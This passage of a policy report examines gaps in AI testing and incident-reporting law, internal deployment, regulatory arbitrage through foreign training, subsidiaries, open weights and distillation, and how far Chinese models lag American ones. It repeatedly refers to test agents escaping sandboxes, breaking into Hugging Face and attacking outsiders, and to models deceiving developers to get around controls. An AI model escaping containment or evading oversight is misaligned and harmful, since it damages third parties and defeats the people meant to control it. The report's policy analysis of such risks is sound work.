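- reporting of serious incidents

Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU covers all four areas with binding law that applies to AI in general and not just to one sector, such as banking. Sixteen address at least three areas in some form, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

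The gap is clearest in testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, six of them binding. Two of those six apply to the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds developers in this way, which appears to conflict with its discussion of Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act. The table above follows the discussion.) Self-assessment appears in 90 of the 136 provisions, and assessment by an independent third party in only 30.

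Outside the EU, no provider in the sample is legally required to report a serious AI incident. Korea has a general AI statute and a compute threshold, but its only provision on incident reporting is voluntary guidance for financial companies. A draft that would extend reporting to operators of high-performance AI was out for consultation in the summer.

Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have an evaluation body of some kind, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Singapore publishes detailed but voluntary testing methods. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would put binding duties on developers. Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years, and Chile's new government has not supported the bill it inherited. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and has nothing in place in any of the four areas.

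Companies can face pressure to comply even without a binding law. The sample includes no binding AI law from Japan, but an expert there told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also sets testing requirements for anyone selling generative AI to the government, so a company that ignores them loses the contract. This pressure can work well on a supplier that wants the government's business, but it has little effect on a foreign developer that doesn't.

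Schwab and colleagues drew their categories partly from the AI Act, which they acknowledge helps to explain why the EU covers them so completely. They chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. They recorded what the texts require but did not check whether anybody complies.

### What brings a developer under each law

A law can apply to a developer based on where it works, where it sells the model, or how much computation it used. Most laws combine these criteria.

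The EU's duties apply to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the 10^25-operation presumption helps determine how strict those duties are. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, so its courts can easily exercise jurisdiction over them.

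If a company in San Francisco trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in California and Germany, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but SB 53 does not treat it as a frontier model. If the company instead uses 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps the model out of Europe, it is subject to SB 53 but not to the EU's duties for providers on its market.

A compute threshold is easy to state, and a developer can predict whether a model will exceed it. But it doesn't count the computation a model uses after training, which can also make the model more capable. The EU and Korea can partly correct for this by designating models that meet other criteria. Fifteen of the other jurisdictions in the study define general-purpose or generative AI only by a written description or by the kind of content it produces. Such definitions can cover a harmless image generator as easily as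 a model that can break into a bank's computer systems.

Whether European rules protect people elsewhere depends on what a company has to change to comply. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. The first is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation only for European customers, so people elsewhere gain little. The second is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view seems stronger for signatories with one flagship model, but it doesn't apply to models the company never sells.

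### Internal use

Rules that apply only from release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such cases to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

Developers have good commercial reasons to keep a strong model to themselves for a while, since it can write their code and help build its successor. Apollo Research argued in 2025 that the most advanced future systems might stay inside the company for long periods, or never be released. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

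Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to models that a company deploys only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question and sets out arguments on both sides. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reads the provisions on scope as suggesting that a company takes on obligations when it deploys a system internally in the EU, but notes that nobody has tested the boundaries. Even on that reading, a company that used a model only at its offices in California could argue that it had deployed nothing in the EU.

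California and New York deal with internal use more explicitly. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. They must review those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. When they report an incident, they must state whether internal use was involved.

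This improves on rules that begin at release, but the state receives the company's opinion of its own model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that developers keep significant discretion over what to include. Quarterly summaries are also slow. OpenAI's agents first tried to get online about nine weeks before the break-in ended, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries.

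### Tests before release, and the firms that run them

Most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected name a kind of test but don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure. None of the provisions they describe specifies how well a tester must isolate a sandbox, so a developer could comply with a testing duty by running an agent in a container that the agent can escape.

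Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A hacking test in a sealed sandbox presumably does not count as real-world testing, but no court has decided whether that changes if the agent escapes.

Incident rules might be expected to fill the gap, since the July break-ins did cause harm. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a September article from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, with the headline "California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks". SB 53's definition helps to explain this. It covers four kinds of event:

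1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Under the law such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

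Nobody died or suffered a reported injury in the break-ins, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. That leaves the fourth kind of reportable incident, deception by the model, which doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. The exception is sensible because otherwise researchers who study deception would have to report every successful experiment. It probably wouldn't have excused OpenAI, whose test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the state would still have had to show deception aimed at OpenAI, and the agents may not have deceived anyone by getting through a badly guarded server.

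Governments are even less likely to learn of near misses. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report one anywhere in their sample. Under the EU's Code, a near miss matters only if the provider has reason to think it undermines the model's safety case. The developer makes that judgment, although a hospital has more reason to worry about a near miss.

Contractors mostly fall outside these laws. SB 53 puts duties on the developer that trained the model, and Article 55 puts them on the provider. Irregular and AISI ran tests in which models attacked outsiders, but neither had trained those models. Regulators also can't enforce the conditions that Anthropic now sets for its outside testers.

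Ordinary law still applies to a contractor that damages a stranger's computer. The owner might sue for negligence, for example, if they find out who did it. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make it easier to sue those who operate or develop an agent that hacks someone. Lawsuits give testers a reason to be careful, but they do not let an inspector look at a sandbox before damage occurs.

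### Military and national-security work

The AI Act excludes systems that a company places on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Selling a model to an army does not exempt it if the company also sells it to the public, but a version built only for the army may be exempt.

Korea's Framework Act likewise doesn't apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or security. A presidential decree defines what this exemption covers, so the government can change it without going back to parliament.

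The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. It has a similar reservation for defence and national security, but would be a weak basis for testing frontier models even without that reservation. Its duties concern the risks of AI systems in general, and Schwab and colleagues concluded that none of the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed it took on an obligation aimed at general-purpose models.

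These exemptions cover some of the work most likely to need a strong sandbox. A defence ministry that wants an agent to attack foreign networks will test it with the safeguards off, perhaps against copies of real systems. If the agent escaped, civilian incident-reporting rules might not apply. The ministry may have strict internal rules, but these are often secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their study for this reason.

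Some testing of commercial models is also becoming secret. The United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June, according to Granados Hernández. Keeping some results secret makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a power station would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. But the owner of a similar power station abroad can't learn from a classified result unless somebody shares it.

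### How strict should the rules be?

The best argument for light rules is that governments do not yet know what to require. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Reed Albergotti makes a similar point in Semafor about aviation, which took decades of accidents and research to become safe. Albergotti accepts that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and sees the White House scheme mainly as a way to give the government early warning.

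Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, opposes licensing in particular. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body to handle. He also worries that industry or its opponents would put pressure on such a body, and that it would hold too much power. But he rejects doing nothing, and wants private organisations to do much of the checking of safety claims.

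A strong regulator can also be dangerous, especially if it works in secret. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI because the dangers are real, but fears that unchecked control would leave the technology in the hands of intelligence services or political appointees.

Industry groups stress cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in December that conflicting state rules burden small companies most. CCIA estimates that a single national approach would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue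 from faster AI adoption. The estimate is also poor evidence about frontier rules, because a threshold of 10^26 operations excludes almost every small company and the firms above it can afford to test.

Critics of light rules reply that voluntary arrangements leave the decision with the company that has the most to lose from a bad result. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that public safety shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge. She compares AI with medicines, which companies must test in trials under a regulator's rules. The comparison is imperfect because drug trials measure fairly well-defined effects, while evaluators still disagree about how to score a model that cheats. But it does show that a government can require tests of a product before knowing whether it is safe.

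The events of July support the critics on some points more than others. They do not show that a licensing body would have spotted the flaw in OpenAI's package server, since AISI is an expert government tester and its own agents still attacked real people. But OpenAI let a suspicious test continue in June and restarted its tests in July without needing anyone's permission, and it chose which week the outside reviewers could examine. A law could have changed all three decisions without setting a standard for a safe model.

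That suggests judging each rule separately. Because test scores are so unreliable, the evidence dilemma is a serious objection to a licence that depends on them, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report a break-in or to check that a hacking test is offline before it starts. Schruers's complaint about conflicting state laws doesn't rule out such duties either, since Congress could impose them nationally. The reworked FRONTIER Act would do so for incident reports, but it would also let states go further, so some of the variation he objects to would remain.

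## How development or testing can escape national rules

A developer can escape some of a country's rules without closing its offices there. It can train a model on machines in a second country, or pay a firm in a third to test it, while its managers stay where they are. Regulatory arbitrage of this sort has five main routes:

| Route | What moves | What loses its hold | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
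| Training in a data centre abroad | The computation | Inspections and shutdown orders that depend on where the machines are | Chips, electricity and export controls |
| Renting chips or models through a foreign subsidiary | The customer's legal address | Bans that name a country or a parent company | Checks on who ultimately owns the customer |
| Hiring a tester abroad | Access to the model, often without safeguards | Rules on how to run a test | A shortage of skilled testers, and fear of leaks |
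| Publishing or downloading open weights | A complete copy of the model | Recalls, safeguards and shutdown orders | The cost of chips to run it |
| Distillation or theft | The model's abilities, or its weights | Duties that applied to the original developer | The original developer's security |

Most of the documented cases since 2025 involve Chinese companies evading American export controls. Those controls are meant to keep technology from China and don't require anyone to test a model, but the cases still show how easily companies can evade national rules and what can stop them.

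### Training in another country

Engineers can manage a training run remotely. If a state can only regulate AI by inspecting local data centres or ordering them to shut down, it loses that power when training moves elsewhere. A law that regulates the developer is harder to escape. California's SB 53 should still apply to a San Francisco company whether its chips are in Texas or Malaysia. To avoid the law, the company would have to move its headquarters and probably many of its researchers, who may not want to go.

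Singapore's rules to conserve scarce land, water and energy pushed data centres across the border to Johor, in southern Malaysia. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and kept strict limits when it lifted the ban in 2022. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* reports that Johor offered cheaper electricity and industrial land at a fraction of the cost. By industry estimates, Johor now has about 5.7 gigawatts of capacity built or planned, against roughly 1.6 for Singapore.

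Access to chips also draws companies abroad. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese companies have looked for them elsewhere. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that they were using data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and many Middle Eastern countries. American developers are also building in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf's plentiful energy and money are enough to explain that choice.

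The US government can limit this route because the chips are American. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. However, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the parties file monthly reports. A Californian developer could therefore move its training to Johor, in Malaysia, more easily than a Malaysian company could expand there. The rule is meant to stop chips from reaching China, and it does very little to stop American developers from moving their training away from American regulators.

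### Renting through a subsidiary

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both companies confirmed this, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on the "1260H list", the Pentagon's list of firms it links to the Chinese military.

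The sales were legal because the list restricts only what the US Department of Defense itself may buy. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) explains that American rules did not broadly cover listed companies' subsidiaries abroad. Developers had to decide for themselves whom to serve, and their policies differed. According to an analysis by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids customers to use them for distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies where it believes it can enforce its protections, but not in Hong Kong.

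Chinese companies have rented chips in much the same way. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the earlier controls restricted shipments to China and to companies with Chinese parents, while those companies could still log in to chips that somebody else owned in a third country. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips* summarises the newspaper's account of how this worked:

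1. Alibaba promised to become a customer of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.
2. Megaspeed used the promise to raise money from investors and bought Nvidia chips.
3. A data centre in Johor, belonging to the Malaysian company YTL, housed the chips, and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ran them.
4. Alibaba and its customers used the chips remotely, over cables that ran through Singapore to China.

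Documents support parts of this account. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged equipment to Apex, an Alibaba company in Singapore, under a June 2024 agreement. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed, worth $13.3 billion in total. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*, which reproduces the Reuters story, lists a $1.52 billion Apex order for 440 systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. But the records don't identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

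The companies deny wrongdoing. YTL called the reports "completely untrue" and said that it supplied only space, power, cooling and connections, according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Both denials could be true even if the newspaper's account is right, because a company can rent chips in Malaysia without anyone sending them to China.

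#### A rule that follows ownership

The November rule is meant to close this gap by basing the licence requirement on who ultimately owns the customer. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold applies to the combined total for linked data centres that share the work, and the rule also covers other countries under American arms embargoes. Existing arrangements need a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

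Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule treats a supplier as knowing about a prohibited use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. The rule also covers customers that train models on a restricted company's behalf.

A company could stay just under the threshold and still train a model that the EU would presume to pose systemic risk. That presumption applies at 10^25 training operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training runs often achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, 750 H100s would perform roughly 10^25 operations in a year, although frontier models improve considerably in that time.

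Remote access to AI chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before the US rule on remote access arrived. People familiar with Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, say it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

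Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is more sceptical of chip controls, arguing that Chinese companies adapted to earlier ones by stockpiling chips, using the cloud to get around the controls and learning to train with fewer chips. The new rule directly targets the cloud workaround, so it may work better than earlier controls did. Nobody can measure its effect yet, and the sources on Moonshot were anonymous.

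#### Export controls on models

A government can also restrict access to a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off. The Atlantic Council says the restrictions ended and access returned on 1 July, but a column in Business Standard says only Fable 5 came back fully and Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

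The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled the servers. Everyone lost access, including Americans, because separating them from foreign users proved impractical. The November rule formally removed a January 2025 export control on model weights that the government had never enforced.

### Hiring a tester abroad

A developer that hires a foreign tester only has to give it access to the model. The sandbox, the logs and the people watching them are then in the tester's country. Inspectors from the developer's home country couldn't visit the site, and any isolation standard that country set would bind the tester only if the law applied to work done abroad.

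Cross-border testing is already common for reasons unrelated to lax rules. AISI tests American models in Britain because it is skilled at testing and the companies agree to it. Developers would currently gain little by sending a test abroad to escape rules on sandbox isolation, because none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied appears to have such rules.

If one country introduced strict rules for test sites, a developer could move its testing abroad much more easily than its training, because it wouldn't have to relocate staff or build a data centre. But skilled testers are scarce, and a developer would hesitate to give an unknown firm a model with its safeguards off.

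The home country could also apply its rules to work done abroad. Anthropic sets its conditions for outside testers by contract, so they apply wherever the tester is. A law could similarly make the developer responsible for how anyone it hires runs a test, in any country. The American chip rule sets a precedent by treating work done for a restricted company much like the company's own.

### Open weights

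Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in any country can download the whole model. The developer can't recall the copies or stop people from modifying them to remove the model's refusals. A regulator can then only pursue the people who misuse a copy, if it can find them.

Late in 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom presented a plan to let the state shut down a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that, according to the state study behind the plan, models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

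Access to chips limits the use of open-weight models much less than it limits training. The Chinese company Z.AI built its GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 750 gigabytes and fits on four of Nvidia's B300 chips with room to spare. The Business Times gives a rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour in late November, so four chips would cost less than $30 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, which is a stronger limit because the newest abilities are not yet available to download.

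Governments have considered restricting open-weight models both where they are used and where they are developed. Singh reports that developers in China worry about an American ban on Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban might stop American businesses from using the models but wouldn't remove existing copies. Business Standard says that China's Ministry of Commerce has discussed export bans on the country's best models with its technology companies. An export ban would probably do more to slow the spread of open weights than an American ban on their use, if China imposed it before the models were published.

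### Distillation and theft

Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which doesn't require access to the original's weights. The new model may acquire the abilities without the safeguards. Its developer has no obligations under the laws that applied to the original unless those laws also cover that developer.

The largest accusation on record concerns Alibaba. In June 2026 Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy business customer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would not have caught it. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba the same month because it suspected distillation. The Singapore subsidiaries are also relevant because a lawful account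 gives a company the answers it would need for unlawful copying.

These accusations come from competitors who would benefit if Washington restricted Chinese rivals. But there is some evidence from the other side that distillation matters. Z.AI delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026, and a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If that is right, American developers can make distillation harder without new legislation by checking who their customers are and watching for unusual patterns of questions.

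Theft of weights would be worse, because the thief gets the original model. The LLaMA leak is the best-known loss of weights. Abiri also mentions a 2023 breach at OpenAI, but it exposed internal details of the company's technology, a much smaller loss than a model's weights.

### The arbitrage argument

Companies and politicians often argue that strict rules are useless because the work will go elsewhere. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

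1. Strict safety rules cost a developer money or time.
2. Another state has weaker rules and can supply the chips, power and staff that the work needs.
3. Moving costs less than the developer would save.
4. Once the work has moved, the strict state's rules no longer apply to it.
5. The resulting model can still harm people in the strict state.

If all five premises are true, the strict state loses the business and is no safer. The premises support a common standard among states, which would remove the weaker rules in premise 2, just as well as they support the usual conclusion that the strict state should relax its rules. Someone who accepts all five still has to explain why relaxing the rules is better than a common standard.

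Premise 5 is the easiest to accept, because an agent that gets online can attack a computer anywhere. Premise 4 depends on how the legislature wrote the law. Premise 3 depends on money, so simple arithmetic can help assess it.

### When moving pays

Let S be what a developer would save from weaker rules and M what it would cost to move. Let q be the chance that the move costs the developer its home market, and L its loss if that happens. All the amounts cover the same period. Moving pays if

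S > M + qL

As an invented example, suppose moving costs $0.3 billion, the chance of losing the home market is 0.2, and the loss would be $5 billion. The right-hand side is 0.3 + 0.2 × 5 = $1.3 billion, so a firm would stay if moving saved it $0.6 billion and move if it saved $3 billion.

A firm's decision to move depends heavily on q, the chance of losing the market. With the same M and L, the firm that saves $0.6 billion would move if q were below 6%, and the one that saves $3 billion would move if q were below 54%. A government that could credibly threaten to close its market to a firm that left might therefore keep the firm, even with fairly expensive rules.

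A law tied to the market instead reduces S. Suppose that $2.8 billion of the $3 billion saving comes from avoiding duties that apply to every model sold in the home market, wherever the developer trained it. If the firm moves but keeps selling there, it still has to meet those duties, so it saves only $0.2 billion, which is less than the cost of moving. To save the full $3 billion, it would have to give up the market, which makes q equal to 1 and the total cost $5.3 billion. Both options cost more than they save, so the firm stays.

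This protection depends on the size of the market. If the home market were worth less than $2.7 billion to the firm, the firm would profit by giving it up, so a small country can't rely on the method as the EU can. The method also fails for a model that the firm keeps for internal use, because the firm isn't selling it.

A firm may also move for a gain unrelated to weaker rules, such as cheap power. If that gain is G, the condition for moving becomes S + G > M + qL. With the figures above, a gain of $1.5 billion is enough to move a firm that saves nothing from weaker rules. Any rule that depended on the location of the firm's machines then stops applying, even though the firm did not move to avoid it. A regulator concerned with safety should care about such moves as much as about deliberate escape.

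For a contract test, the extra cost of going abroad (M) and the chance of losing the market (q) are both tiny. If hiring a foreign tester costs an extra $2 million and the chance of losing the market is one in a thousand, any saving above $7 million would justify sending the test abroad, which is a fairly low threshold.

The condition assumes that a firm can estimate all four quantities, but firms can't. It also leaves out other states' responses. *Trust AI Regulation* (2024), a game-theory paper, lists relocation and competition between regulatory blocs among the factors its model omits, so formal models have not settled the matter either.

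### What developers say and what they do

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said that it had no plans to go. In April 2025, in a response to a British government consultation on copyright, OpenAI said that companies choose where to train models partly on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Abiri quotes this passage, but it is poor evidence about safety rules because the consultation was about copyright. Abiri also cites a survey by the industry group Tech Nation in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The group's evidence pointed to shortages of capital and skilled staff as reasons.

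Such warnings are easy to make, and a company gains if legislators believe them. Later in 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic asked California for stronger regulation. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (2026).

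A company about to leave California would have little reason to ask for tougher laws there. But these two companies gave up fairly little by asking. Both were under pressure after the summer's incidents, and a large developer may welcome rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The requests show that both companies could accept stricter rules, at least of the kinds they proposed.

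### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied for decades whether factories leave countries with strict environmental laws. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can encourage cleaner technology. He uses this to dispute the first premise of the arbitrage argument, that rules are costly. He is arguing against deregulation and favours examples that suit his case, such as Tesla's growth under California's electric-car rules. The review is stronger support, but it covers industries in which moving a plant is very expensive, so its findings may reflect a high M more than a low S.

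Spyware is a less comforting comparison. In 2013, the dozens of states that coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to cover spyware, but some states never joined the arrangement and others enforced the controls loosely. The Atlantic Council mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around restrictions. For example, after Israeli export controls restricted the Israeli vendor QuaDream, it created a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

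The Atlantic Council applies this lesson about spyware vendors to China's access to American models. The comparison works well here because an AI customer can register a Singapore subsidiary as easily as a spyware vendor can. The Council therefore recommends requiring resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners, tracking the people who run restricted companies, extending the screening of investment abroad, and acting with allies.

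The comparison with spyware is weaker for training. A spyware company mainly needs a few skilled programmers, whereas a frontier developer needs many thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can see a large data centre and can control the chips going into it. Contract testing is more like spyware development, because a small team with a login can do it almost anywhere.

### Do strict markets export their rules?

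The main counter-argument to concerns about arbitrage is the "Brussels Effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. She argues that the EU's market is so valuable that companies follow its rules even where those rules have no legal force. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that people have turned this description into a claim that European rules deserve to govern everyone, when companies may only be managing their risks. That is a fair point about legitimacy, but it matters less here, because a test that a company runs out of self-interest can still reveal a dangerous ability. However, the effect doesn't reach models that a company never sells in the EU.

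The EU also tries to prevent escape through the text of the AI Act. The Act covers providers that place a model on the EU market and some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. The stated aim, in a recital, is to prevent circumvention. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) identifies a possible way around the clause on output. Without moving anything abroad, a company could put a person between the AI system and the final decision, then argue that the output reaching the EU was a human's.

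### No known case of flight from safety rules

There appears to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving training or testing to another country to avoid safety rules. The recorded moves had other causes. Data centres went to Johor for land and electricity, and Chinese companies spent billions of dollars renting chips in South-East Asia because a foreign export control stopped them from buying the chips at home. Those companies were responding to regulation, but it denied them something essential. A developer would save far less by avoiding a typical safety law.

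This absence of cases is only weak evidence about the future. Authorities in California and the EU have been able to enforce their rules for less than a year, and neither set of rules makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before release. A company that left to avoid safety rules could also give cheap electricity as its reason, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

Some rules are much more likely than others to drive developers away. A licensing requirement that delayed a flagship model by six months could make S very large, because a competitor might release first. Reporting a break-in, or checking that a hacking test is offline, costs almost nothing by comparison. The third premise is very hard to believe for these lighter rules, at least when a company would have to move its headquarters to escape them.

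## Testing and supervision of frontier AI in China

Several Chinese companies already build models that are only months behind those of the American leaders, so frontier AI work can fall outside Western testing arrangements without relocating. China regulates these companies, in some respects more tightly than the United States regulates its own. But the tests that Chinese law is known to require mostly examine what a chatbot tells the public, so a model could pass them all and still be able to take over a hospital's network.

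### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older American ones. The Chinese models were GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest usually need ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

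AISI then ran the models on "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the "4 to 7 months" in AISI's headline. AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks to test on. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

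The American centre, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 more broadly. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, as AISI's short tasks did. Across hacking, software, science and mathematics, it places GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across several fields, according to Signal and Syntax.

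Epoch AI, a research group, uses a composite of many benchmarks to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. If its estimated score had to be higher, the lag would be six months.

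| Model | Tester | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several fields | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, in Signal and Syntax | Several fields | About 8 months |
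| Best open-weight models | Epoch AI | Composite of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |

The sources differ on whether the open models' lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking has shrunk. Epoch's previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag on its broader measure has grown slightly. Both could be right, since hacking is only a small part of what Epoch measures.

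Epoch's figure also measures China only indirectly, because it covers open-weight models from any country and leaves out Chinese models available only through the developer's servers. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading American companies don't always release their best models.

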